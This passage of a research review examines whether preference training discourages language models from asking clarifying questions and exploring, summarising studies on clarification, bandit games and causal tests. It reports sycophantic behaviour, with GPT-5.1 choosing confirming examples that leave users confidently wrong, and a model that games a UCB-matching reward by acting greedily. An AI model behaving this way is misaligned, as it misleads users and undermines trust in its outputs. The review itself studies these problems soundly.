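| Llama after SFT | 15.2 | 2.2 | 16.7 |
| Llama after SFT and DPO | 11.2 | 2.1 | 16.1 |
| Llama after SFT and PPO | 12.1 | 2.6 | 14.1 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the Llama model's average rate of grounding acts fell by 7.0% after PPO and by 12.1% after DPO. These figures are averages of the relative changes in three acts. After PPO, follow-ups fell by 20% and acknowledgements by 16%, but clarifications rose by 15%. After DPO, the Mistral model used fewer follow-ups but more of the other two acts, and more grounding acts in total. However, it agreed less with people about when to use them.

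Questions, counting follow-ups and clarifications together, became less common in all three comparisons. They fell from 20.5% of messages to 16.9% in the Mistral model, and from 17.5% to 13.3% after DPO and 14.7% after PPO in the Llama models. Follow-ups account for nearly all of the decline. Clarifications were so rare that their small changes could easily be chance. The drop in Mistral's follow-ups is also uncertain, since the margin of error on each rate is about three percentage points.

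### Questions in the preference data

Shaikh and colleagues looked for a cause in the training data and found that 13.77% of the preferred answers in UltraFeedback contain a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. If there are equal numbers of preferred and rejected answers, those containing a question were preferred about 43% of the time.

That preference is mild, but the training objective magnifies it. If judges rejected answers with questions at this rate when the answers were otherwise equal, a model at the optimum with $\beta$ at 0.1 would be about 18 times as likely to reply without a question as with one. The drop in questions from the trained models was far smaller. One possible reason is that most of the penalty comes from other differences between the answers. Weaker answers may contain more questions, and the count includes every question, even a closing offer to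 explain further. The penalty may also transfer only weakly from the requests in UltraFeedback to conversations about a person's feelings.

The count shows that a widely used preference dataset can discourage questions without anyone intending it. It is not evidence of what people prefer, because AI systems made the judgements in UltraFeedback.

### Judging a question before its answer

Human labellers might have the same tendency if they see only the first turn of a conversation. Suppose half of all washing machines that stop before the spin cycle have a blocked drain. A model that always diagnoses a blocked drain is right half the time. Another model first asks whether there is water left in the drum, and is right 80% of the time once it has the reply. But to prefer the question, a labeller has to imagine the user's reply and trust that the model will use it well.

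In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that this is why chatbots so often assume one meaning of an ambiguous request. They also object to deciding each comparison by majority vote. Labellers who have the most common meaning in mind will be happy with an answer that assumes it, so that answer wins the vote even if it is useless to everyone else. A clarifying question can serve both groups, but only if each person judges the exchange after receiving an answer.

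They present this explanation as speculation. Their experiments test the remedy, which is to judge a question by what happens next, but they do not test the explanation on human labellers.

### Labels from later turns

Zhang and colleagues used questions that people had typed into Google, many of which had several accepted answers because annotators had read them differently. They treated each accepted answer as the one a different simulated user wanted. For each question, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Another model played each user and replied to the clarifying questions, and a third model then gave a final answer. They scored each clarifying question and the direct answer by the share of users who got the answer they wanted, with ties going to the direct answer.

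Suppose three of four users mean American football and the fourth means soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies three. A clarifying question satisfies all four if the model then answers each correctly, so it becomes the preferred reply in the training data. If all four mean the same sport, the direct answer and the question both satisfy everyone, and the tie rule favours the direct answer.

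Models trained on these labels with DPO did better than models trained on the scores of an ordinary reward model, which had learned from 3.8 million judgements of single turns. The table shows the overlap between the final answers and the ones users wanted, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly, after SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
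| Always asks first, after SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks first, DPO on single-turn scores | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks first, DPO on later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Labels based on later turns raised the result by five to seven points for all three models, while single-turn scores raised it clearly for only one.

Zhang and colleagues also trained models that, unlike these versions, could either ask or answer, and DPO made them ask more often. The share of prompts on which the model asked a question rose from 12% to 56% for Llama 2, from 40% to 57% for Llama 3 and from 43% to 61% for Gemma. DPO was associated with fewer questions in the Mistral run, but it produced more here, where the labels rewarded useful questions.

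The models were much worse at choosing which prompts to ask about. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which prompts were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often at random. Asking also improved the final answers to prompts with only one meaning, even though there was nothing to clarify. This may be because the simulated user had access to the right answer and its replies contained hints. Zhang and colleagues discarded replies that gave the answer away outright, but subtler hints could have remained. Real users who don't know the answer couldn't give such hints, so some of the gain may disappear in practice.

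### Asking as one of two actions

In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built preference data around the choice between asking and answering. Their method, Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT), uses DPO's usual training objective and changes only the preference pairs. They started mainly from Zephyr, a version of Mistral 7B trained with SFT on UltraChat and then DPO on UltraFeedback. Shaikh and colleagues copied that recipe for their own Mistral run.

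Each pair starts with a real reply from a conversation, which either asks for clarification or answers. Another model writes a reply that does the opposite, and this becomes the rejected one. During training, the model being trained also writes its own reply:

1. If it answers where it should have asked, or asks where it should have answered, its reply replaces the rejected one.
2. If it makes the right choice, a simulated user responds to any question, and the conversation continues until the model gives an answer.
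3. If that answer is right, the whole exchange becomes the preferred example. If it is wrong, the exchange becomes the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues tested ACT on conversations about financial tables, where a question about "recorded investment" might refer to leases or loans. With only 50 conversations to learn from, ACT scored 82.2 on choosing when to ask, compared with 69.0 for SFT on the same conversations. With 250, the gap was much smaller, at 89.6 to 86.9. On a reading comprehension task, SFT was slightly better at choosing when to ask with 100 and 250 conversations, though ACT still gave better answers.

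Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without simulated later turns, the score for choosing when to ask fell only from 82.2 to 81.4, but the quality of answers after a clarification fell from 57.2 to 50.1. When they picked the preferred and rejected actions at random, the score for choosing when to ask dropped to 63.2. Models may therefore be able to learn when to ask from good examples of single decisions. The later turns seem to matter more for asking something useful and using the reply.

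Zephyr's earlier DPO on data that penalise questions didn't prevent it from learning to ask them. After ACT with 50 conversations, Zephyr scored 82.2, while the original Mistral 7B, which had been through neither SFT nor DPO, scored 75.7. Zephyr's advantage may come from its SFT.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

A more general solution is to reward each reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did this by letting a language model play the user for a few more turns after each reply. If $m$ is the reply, $h$ the conversation so far, $f$ the turns that follow and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is the average value of the whole conversation over possible continuations:

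$$\mathrm{MR}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R^*(h, m, f \mid g)\right]$$

The value $R^*$ combines success at the task, a penalty for long conversations, and a language model's rating of how interactive the conversation was. A question raises the reward if the conversation then goes better, but adds nothing by itself, except perhaps through the interactivity rating. An unnecessary question takes up the user's time and lowers the reward.

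Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way to help with documents, programs and mathematics problems, and compared it with the same model given a prompt that encouraged questions. The version trained with DPO on new conversations solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, against 12.5% for the prompted model, and 13.0% of its programs passed their tests, against 11.0%. The paper's headline figure of 18.5% better performance is relative, and the absolute gains are only a few percentage points. Interactivity rose much more, from 62 to 92 out of 100 on the document task, but this is less surprising because the reward included an interactivity rating.

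On the document task, Wu and colleagues also compared rewards that accounted for the next one to three turns with rewards for the immediate reply alone. Accounting for later turns led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction. This supports the view that judging one turn at a time hurts performance, at least with simulated users.

Simulated users can be unrealistically patient and clear about what they want, so tests with real people are important. Wu and colleagues had 201 online workers write documents with an AI assistant and found that their model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. So people preferred the more inquisitive assistant after working with it, an experience that labellers comparing single replies don't have.

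*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to ask clarifying questions about image requests. If someone asks for a picture of a family having breakfast, a model could ask about the food, the room, the time of day and many other details. The training rewards a series of questions by how much the replies improve the result, so the model has to learn which details matter. The paper reports that what the model learned with simulated users carried over to human users.

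### When not asking is right

More questions are not always better, because a model told to ask them may still ask at the wrong times. Shaikh and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to clarify, follow up and acknowledge like a trained therapist, without overdoing it. The model then asked follow-ups in 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters. Its agreement with the supporters on when to follow up doubled but stayed low, and its few clarifications came at the wrong moments.

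Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, give a simple rule for deciding. They subtract a cost from the accuracy of the final answer:

$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha \times \text{questions} - \beta \times \text{words}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty for asking a question and $\beta$ is the penalty for each word in the final answer. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. If answers are equally long, the model should ask when the expected gain in accuracy exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose a guess would score 60 out of 100 on average, and an answer after a question would score 75. The model should ask if the penalty for a question is 2 points but guess if it is 20, as it might be for a driver using a voice assistant.

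A model can also handle an ambiguous question without guessing or asking. A question about how many national basketball championships Louisville has won could refer to the men's team or the women's, and a model can give both numbers in one sentence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) similarly distinguishes research agents that ask, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of noticing the missing information. Stating an assumption is often the best choice when a mistake is easy to correct.

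Berant and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B on simulated conversations. They gave it the costs in the prompt and repeatedly fine-tuned it on conversations that earned high rewards. Before training, the model asked questions in response to 67% of ambiguous general knowledge prompts and 65% of clear ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Training lowered these rates to 40% and 26%, and accuracy improved on both kinds of prompt. On questions about financial tables, the model had asked too rarely. Training raised the rate from 18% to 43% on ambiguous prompts and from 5% to 21% on clear ones, and accuracy again improved.

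Asking fewer questions can therefore be an improvement. Berant and colleagues also calculated which actions would have scored highest with hindsight, and on the general knowledge questions the model should have asked about only 36% of the ambiguous prompts. That figure depends on the penalties they chose, which ranged from 0 to 20 points per question and did not come from real users. Asking can do harm even without a penalty. When they forced the untrained model to ask every time, its accuracy on clear prompts fell from 35.6 to 31.9.

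A question is also wasted if the user cannot answer it or has already answered it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) counts a model's question about a software problem as answerable only if it asks for something missing from the report that the user is likely to know. A model usually has no reason to ask when it can find the answer itself, for example by opening a file.

### Real chats and newer assistants

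Chatbots often seem to guess wrong about what users want. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed real chats with OpenAI models, collected from two services, and conversations in which a person played the assistant. Users corrected the assistant or reworded an earlier request in about 23% of their messages to the models, compared with about 7% when a person played the assistant.

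They also report that language models were three times less likely than humans to clarify. This figure compares the assistants, which clarified in 2% of their turns, with their own users, who clarified in 6%. People playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Their tasks were different from the models', so this second comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest that the models clarified less than a human in the same role. The two differed more clearly in how often they gave more than the user had asked for, which the models did in 45% of their turns and the people in 5%. The models may avoid asking by covering several possibilities at once.

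The researchers used these logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening messages. The right response to each message depended on how a model trained on the logs predicted the user would continue. It was to ask a clarifying question if the model predicted a correction or a request for clarification, and to ask a follow-up question first if it predicted a follow-up. Models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were right 96% of the time when no question was needed, but only 2% of the time when one was. They averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from choosing at random.

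The 2% probably overstates the problem. One of the messages that supposedly calls for clarification is "What causes tailbone pain?", and a list of common causes is a good reply to that. Still, the result shows how strongly these models defaulted to answering. That default is easy to change. Without retraining, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when the researchers added an instruction to ask wherever a similar prediction model expected trouble. It helped the score that the same kind of prediction decided both when to add the instruction and which response was right.

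Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found a similar gap between ability and behaviour in ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of the models recognised 60 to 80% of ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when told to answer the same questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less often.

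Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards replies that people rate as helpful, which teaches models to hide uncertainty. That fits the evidence from preference data, but they did not compare any model before and after preference training. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, which weakens the evidence that they could recognise ambiguity. And a model may reasonably treat a question as an instruction to answer it.

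All of these models are now old, and more recent work has moved towards agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. This work increasingly measures whether a model asks at the right time. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. The agent asked before answering on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it correctly decided whether to ask on about 84% of all instructions, vague and complete. Other methods that asked about equally often differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

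Some current agents ask questions when their instructions are incomplete. In one *AM-Bench* (2026) run, GPT-Sol had to filter bank transactions without knowing which company to look for. It asked for the company, where to save the results and what format to use. In another run, it had full instructions and finished the task without asking anything. GLM-5.3, an open model, also asked for a missing goal. We can't infer from these individual examples how often such agents ask, or whether preference training made them more or less likely to ask.

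## Do tuned models gather evidence and test hypotheses?

When finished assistants can choose their own actions and see the results, many stop exploring too early. They settle on the first option that works reasonably well, or miss rules that a few more tests would reveal. Some newer models do much better. It is much less clear whether preference training affects this behavior, because the main experiments either test models that are already finished or train them further on the test itself.

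These experiments test active inquiry more directly than a count of the questions a model asks users. The model can get the missing information by acting, so it doesn't depend on anyone's patience or knowledge.

### Two slot machines

The simplest of these tests is the multi-armed bandit. A player has several options, called arms, each with an unknown average reward. In every round the player picks one arm and sees the resulting reward. Unlike InstructGPT's bandit, which lasts one round, this test offers the same arms in every round, so the player can learn from earlier choices.

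Suppose machine A pays £1 in 60% of rounds and machine B pays £1 in 40%. A greedy player, who always picks the machine with the best average so far, starts by trying each machine once. There is a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that A pays nothing and B pays out. A's average is then zero, while B's stays above zero because B has already paid once, so the player never goes back to A.

Regret measures what such mistakes cost. If $\mu^*$ is the average payoff of the best option and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average payoff of the option chosen in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

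$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right)$$

Each choice of B costs £0.20. The unlucky greedy player chooses B in 99 of the first 100 rounds, for a regret of £19.80, and keeps losing at the same rate. Someone who chose at random would lose about £10 per 100 rounds indefinitely, because their choices would vary but wouldn't depend on what they had seen.

A standard solution is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It picks the option with the highest value of

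$$Q(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N(a)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the option's average so far, $N(a)$ is the number of times the player has tried it, and $C$ sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose that after ten rounds A has paid nothing in one try and B has paid out in four tries of nine. With $C$ at 0.5, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.70, so the algorithm tries A again. The bonus for a neglected option rises slowly as the rounds go by, which means UCB never gives up on anything for good.

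### Early stopping

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on games like these without special training for them. Later papers describe the models as failing to explore reliably. *When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 did better with certain prompts, and that models did better with a summary of each option's record than with a raw list of past rounds. These models are now old. GPT-4 had also already been through RLHF, so its results alone could not show what RLHF had changed.

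*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how models fail by testing Google's Gemma 2, at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on 64 games with ten buttons and 50 rounds each. When the models reasoned in writing before each choice, the smallest tried 40% of the buttons on average, and the other two tried 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. After the first ten rounds, they hardly tried any new buttons and mostly kept pressing the best one they had found.

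The smallest model also repeated an action up to 96% of the time if that action appeared very often in the record of past rounds, even when its reward was low. The largest model did so up to 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues compare this repetition to a bias in systems trained to copy demonstrations, and suspect that it comes from pretraining on text.

The larger model could usually work out how to explore, but it usually didn't act on the result. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter version to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

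This gap between calculation and action resembles the behaviour of the chatbots that could recognise an ambiguous question but answered it anyway. The experiment gives no evidence that training for approval caused both problems, because it compares model sizes and prompts rather than the same Gemma model before and after preference training.

### Training on the payoffs

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning, using the games' payoffs as the reward. Regret fell for both. The smallest model's coverage, the share of buttons it tried, first dropped and then rose, ending about 12 percentage points higher than before training. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for trying each new button, coverage reached 70%, compared with about 50% without the bonus.

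The same method taught the smallest model noughts and crosses. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Against a strong search program, it went from losing nearly every game to drawing.

Making the models try every button once at the start improved results the most. With this change, the largest model came close to UCB without any training. So these models could use information well once they had it, and their main weakness was failing to gather it.

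*When Greedy Wins* found that training can also push the other way. Chen and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 Instruct, an open model already tuned to follow instructions, with 7 billion parameters. They trained one copy on the payoffs and rewarded another whenever it chose what UCB would have chosen. A third copy went through SFT on worked examples of UCB calculations. Each then played 64 games with five options and 300 rounds. The last column below counts the games in which the player never picked the best option again after round 150:

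| Player | Picked the best option | Picked the best so far | Abandoned the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always greedy | 71.7% | 98.3% | 16 games |
| UCB | 80.6% | 95.4% | 3 games |
| Qwen before this training | 63.1% | 65.4% | 0 games |
| Qwen trained on payoffs | 79.8% | 91.7% | 3 games |
| Qwen rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7% | 97.0% | 6 games |
| Qwen after SFT on UCB | 81.3% | 95.5% | 4 games |

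All three kinds of training made the model more successful and much quicker to settle on one option. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains come largely from better exploitation, meaning better use of options that already look good, and that the trained models are more likely to give up on the best option early. The first conclusion fits the table well, but the second is based on a handful of games. The copy trained on payoffs abandoned the best option exactly as often as UCB did, and the difference between six games and three could easily be chance.

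The copy rewarded for matching UCB shows stronger evidence of a real change in strategy, because its written reasoning uses a different formula. In 98% of its explanations, the model replaced $\ln t$ with $\ln(N(a) + 1)$, so an option's bonus depends only on how often the model has tried that option. In the example with two slot machines, A's score would be 0.42 instead of 0.76. It would stay at 0.42 for as long as the model left A alone, without the slow rise that brings UCB back to neglected options.

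Chen and colleagues trace this to the reward. As a game goes on, UCB increasingly picks the option with the best results so far. It did so in 83% of the first 50 rounds, the length of a training game. A model rewarded for matching UCB can therefore earn most of the reward by being greedy. A model trained by SFT to imitate UCB followed its choices more closely under familiar conditions, but another SFT model, trained only on payoffs of 0 and 1, made arithmetic mistakes when it met negative payoffs.

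The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Before training, Gemma 2 settled on an option too soon, and training on payoffs made it try more of them. Qwen initially moved between options, picking the best one so far in only 49% of the first 50 rounds, and training made it stick with one. In both cases, training rewarded whatever improved the payoff. Gemma also had more options to try in fewer rounds, and the studies measured different things.

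The row for Qwen before training describes an instruction-tuned model that was not greedy enough, so tuning a model as an assistant doesn't always make it greedy. But the row doesn't describe the base model, so we can't tell whether tuning had made Qwen more or less willing to explore.

### Misleading names

In *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026), the three options had names that suggested how good they were. In the simplest version, the options always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each one once was enough to find the best. When the names were helpful, the best option was called "Highest" and the worst "Lowest". When they were misleading, those two names were swapped. A neutral comparison used random strings of letters and digits as names.

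The figures below come from a version in which the model recommended clothes. Austin and colleagues rescaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best option and 1 means always choosing the worst:

| Player | Random strings | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
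| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Olmo picked the worst option in every round because of that option's name. Qwen3 explored about as well as UCB when the names were meaningless, but almost stopped exploring when they were meaningful. Rank names hardly affected Gemini, but misleading names that drew on knowledge about clothes and climate raised its regret to 0.56. Each figure for a language model averages only ten runs, which is enough to establish the largest differences but not the small ones.

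The models also explored considerably more when Austin and colleagues made the payoffs negative (−25, −50 and −75). A bandit algorithm should treat the two games alike, since the gaps between the options are the same. The models seem to have treated 25 as a decent result and −75 as a bad one, so they tried other options only in the second case.

Relying on names is often sensible. A farmer choosing between "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert" shouldn't need to plant both. But it is a mistake to keep trusting the name once there are results to go by, or never to check it when checking takes only one round out of many.

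Austin and colleagues attribute the bias to associations learned in pretraining. This is plausible because ordinary text often links words such as "highest" with good outcomes. But all three models were instruction-tuned, and without a base model for comparison, later training could have strengthened or weakened those associations.

### Choosing experiments

Unlike a bandit player, who only has to find the best option, a scientist also has to work out why it works. The blicket detector tests this skill on a small scale. In the 2023 comparison with children, the models only read about experiments the children had run. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let models run their own experiments.

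The researchers turned the blicket detector into a text game. The model could put an object on the detector, take one off, look around, or leave early if it judged that it had enough information. Afterwards it answered true-or-false questions about which objects were blickets and how the detector worked. The models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

An example with three objects shows why the choice of tests matters. If at least one object is a blicket, there are 11 possible rules. Seven are disjunctive, where any blicket starts the machine, and four are conjunctive, where the machine needs two or three blickets together. If a model tries each object alone and nothing happens, only the four conjunctive rules remain, so it needs to try a pair. A model that favors single-cause rules may instead report that it has found no blickets, or keep repeating single tests.

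The models had trouble with conjunctive rules even when the evidence for them was as strong as for disjunctive ones, a bias they share with adults. This held across model families, sizes and prompts, and the trouble got worse with more objects.

Choosing their own tests helped the adults in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*. The models studied by GX-Chen and colleagues could choose their own tests from the beginning but still failed, because they also based those choices on the disjunctive rule.

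GX-Chen and colleagues then changed how the models worked, without retraining them:

1. They asked the model for possible rules and discarded duplicates.
2. They gave every remaining rule equal weight, however often the model would normally have suggested it.
3. They told the model to choose actions that would rule out as many of these as possible.
4. They removed the rules that the results contradicted, and repeated the process.

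If eight rules are equally likely, the most informative yes-or-no test would come out one way under four of them and the other way under the rest. That test gives one bit of information, while a test that separates one rule from the other seven gives about 0.54 bits on average. With enough different rules on the list, the models explored better and did as well on conjunctive rules as on disjunctive ones.

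This suggests that the models could think of the right rule but gave it too little weight. The problem closely resembles the mode collapse described earlier, where an answer remains possible but hardly ever appears, and the remedy also works by restoring variety. Here, though, the variety was useful because each hypothesis was tested.

GX-Chen and colleagues suspect that the models inherited the bias from training data. Human writing is a likely source, but adult labellers might also contribute, since they share the bias and may find single-cause explanations more convincing. Comparisons between model families, sizes and prompts cannot separate these two sources. If a base model also preferred single causes, that would suggest the bias came from human writing.

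The basic disjunctive games are too easy to tell us much about more recent agents. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, every agent solved them in every run, so the benchmark adds harder conditions with five objects and a limit of 75 steps, where an agent can fail by answering too soon or by never answering. Real research is harder in other ways. A blicket machine always reports correctly, and there are no hidden causes. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) want agents to cope with selection bias, measurement error and hidden factors that influence both a supposed cause and its effect.

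### Tests that could prove a hypothesis wrong

A good test of an idea is often one that could count against it. In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sequences. Many thought it was even numbers rising by two and proposed sequences such as 8-10-12. The real rule was any increasing numbers, so these sequences also fitted it and couldn't show them their mistake. Trying 1-2-3, which fitted the real rule but not theirs, would have shown that their rule was too narrow.

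*FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) had language models play games of this kind, with another model judging whether each proposal followed the rule. Players were less likely to find the rule when a larger share of their tests fitted their current hypothesis. Mistakes by the judging model made almost no difference. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a similar measure for both number sequences and blickets, comparing how many of a model's tests are incompatible with its hypothesis and how many are compatible.

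A link between compatible tests and failure doesn't prove that the tests caused the failure. Players with poor hypotheses may also test them badly. Compatible tests aren't always a mistake, either. If few sequences fit the true rule, most sequences that break the hypothesis will break the true rule too, and testing sequences that fit the hypothesis is close to the best strategy. This strategy works poorly in Wason's game because the true rule is broader than the one people guess.

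The habit also has an obvious source other than RLHF. Models learn from text written by people, and people already showed the same habit in 1960.

### When the model chooses the evidence

An assistant can also affect how well its user tests ideas. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this with 557 people and a version of Wason's game in which the hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each participant saw 2-4-6, stated a hypothesis and rated how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 then supplied another sequence, and the participant could revise the hypothesis. There were three rounds.

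The participants did not choose the tests themselves. GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, and the researchers varied how it did so. They gave some participants the ordinary model, with no instructions about how to pick sequences. For others, they told it to confirm the participant's hypothesis or to contradict it, always within the real rule. Another group saw random sequences of even numbers. Confidence is on a scale from 0 to 100:

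| How GPT-5.1 chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| As it normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| To contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who worked with the ordinary model. They also became much less confident, which was appropriate because most of them were still wrong. People who worked with the ordinary model became slightly more confident in hypotheses that were nearly always wrong. The difference between ordinary and contradicting sequences is less certain because it is only just significant in a one-sided test.

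The choice of examples appears to matter more than a flattering tone. In another group, GPT-5.1 had instructions to make people feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to show. People in that group found the rule 11.8% of the time, twice as often as those using the ordinary model, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

Batista and Griffiths also show that a perfectly rational user would be misled. Suppose a user thinks "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely rules. The broader rule is true, and one in ten of its sequences rises by two, so a random example would contradict the narrow rule nine times out of ten. But suppose the user proposes the narrow rule and the assistant picks an example to fit it. If the user believes the example was chosen independently of their proposal, they should become 91% sure of the narrow rule,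 and 99.9% sure after three such examples.

Suppose that half of such users propose the narrow rule and half the broad one, and each gets a single example that fits the proposal. Their average belief in the narrow rule is still exactly 50%, so the group has learned nothing, although many of its members have become more certain. The effect is hard to notice from inside a conversation because every example is true and together they seem to be evidence. A chatbot could mislead the owner of the washing machine in the same way by listing real signs of a burned-out motor and leaving out those that point to the drain.

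The result gives little evidence about whether GPT-5.1 can look for a rule itself, because its task was to supply examples to someone else. It also doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Batista and Griffiths name RLHF as one of four possible causes, since raters may have rewarded agreement. The model might also have treated a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it, favored a consistent continuation of the conversation, or processed the facts differently after reading the user's opinion. The researchers tested none of these explanations and used only one version of the model.

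### Following instructions to explore

Preference training might help with active inquiry because it helps teach models to follow instructions. A base model continues text, but to investigate anything over 50 rounds, it would have to give one valid command at a time, keep to the goal and respond to each result instead of inventing the next one. The bandit researchers could not assume that models would give valid commands. Schmied and colleagues subtracted 5 from the reward whenever a reply contained no valid action, and Chen and colleagues also penalised invalid replies.

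Several of the remedies in these experiments are instructions, so they work only if the model follows instructions. Asking Gemma 2 to reason in writing raised its coverage from about 25% to as much as 65%. GX-Chen and colleagues told models to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. Austin and colleagues found that a warning about misleading names usually increased exploration a little, and that adding an instruction to explore increased it much more.

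Such instructions can interfere with what the test is supposed to measure, because a model that explores when instructed to has not decided for itself that exploring is worthwhile. Austin and colleagues' instruction also made results worse in many games where the names were accurate. Still, a user who wants a careful investigation probably cares more about whether the model can do one on request than whether it would have thought to do one unprompted.

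It is unclear how much of this ability comes from preference training. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF model had an advantage on unfamiliar instructions, which is some evidence that RLHF adds to it. But SFT also teaches instruction-following, and it taught both Gemma 2 and Qwen to play bandits about as well as UCB. Obedience is also a drawback if a model tries to support every hypothesis a user mentions.

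A fair test would give the same bandit and blicket games to a base model, to the version after SFT and to the version after preference training. Researchers would need a way to play the base model without requiring well-formed replies, for example by reading the probability it assigns to each button, much as West and Potts did for rock paper scissors. They would also have to measure coverage and regret. A base model may well try more buttons just because its choices are more random, and that would count as better inquiry only if its later choices made use of the results. Models from each stage have been released for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, so researchers already have models they could test. Without such a comparison, they can't attribute the poor exploration in these experiments to RLHF.

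## Can human feedback be made to reward the search for new answers?

Human feedback can be made to reward the search for new answers to some extent. Developers can change which answers the judges see, or add a reward for answers that are unfamiliar or unlike one another. In experiments, such changes have often made answers more varied and sometimes better. There is less evidence that these changes lead to new correct answers, and nearly all of it comes from mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers instead of a person.

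### Which answers the judges see

In offline preference training, the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons between two answers. Xie and colleagues describe the standard version, in which both answers come from the reference model. If the reference model never produced an answer, training can favour it only by generalising from similar answers.

In online training, the model keeps writing new answers, judges compare them, and the next update uses the judges' choices. The answers being compared therefore change as the model does. But the model still samples from its own probabilities, and nothing encourages it to try unusual answers. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration.

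Deliberate exploration means choosing answers because a judgement on them would be informative. If developers are already 99% sure which of two answers the judges will prefer, the judges' choice gives them only about 0.08 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit if they have no idea. The useful comparisons involve answers whose quality is still unknown. An even chance either way isn't enough, because two nearly identical answers will also split the judges evenly, and developers learn nothing from that about what makes an answer good.

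### An answer with a one-in-a-million chance

Suppose a starting model gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts and an ordinary one the rest of the time, and 80 of 100 judges would prefer the excellent one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, fully maximizing the RLHF objective would multiply the odds of the excellent answer by $4^{10}$, or about 1.05 million, so the resulting model would give it about half the time.

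Training is unlikely to produce this ideal model, because judges can't prefer an answer they never see. On average, the excellent answer appears once in a million samples. If developers sample 64 answers to the prompt, the chance that it is among them is about 1 in 16,000. A labeller who spent a minute on each of a million answers would need about eight years of full-time work.

Random sampling works much better when judges can reward partial progress. Suppose the excellent answer combines three unusual steps, and the model takes each with a probability of 1 in 100. All three appear together only about once in a million samples. But if judges prefer answers with one good step to answers with none, training can make that step common before the model finds the next. Each step might then take only about 100 samples to find. The judges who favoured any progress towards overtaking a car in Enduro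 helped similarly. Rewarding partial progress doesn't work if the early steps look pointless until the last one is in place, as they might in a difficult proof.

### When passive exploration fails

Xie and colleagues prove that passive exploration can fail badly when the KL penalty is weak. Their proof uses a choice between just two answers and a reference model that almost never gives the better one. For values of $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a fixed chance that every model produced by online DPO falls short of the best achievable objective by at least 1/8, for as many as

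$$\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

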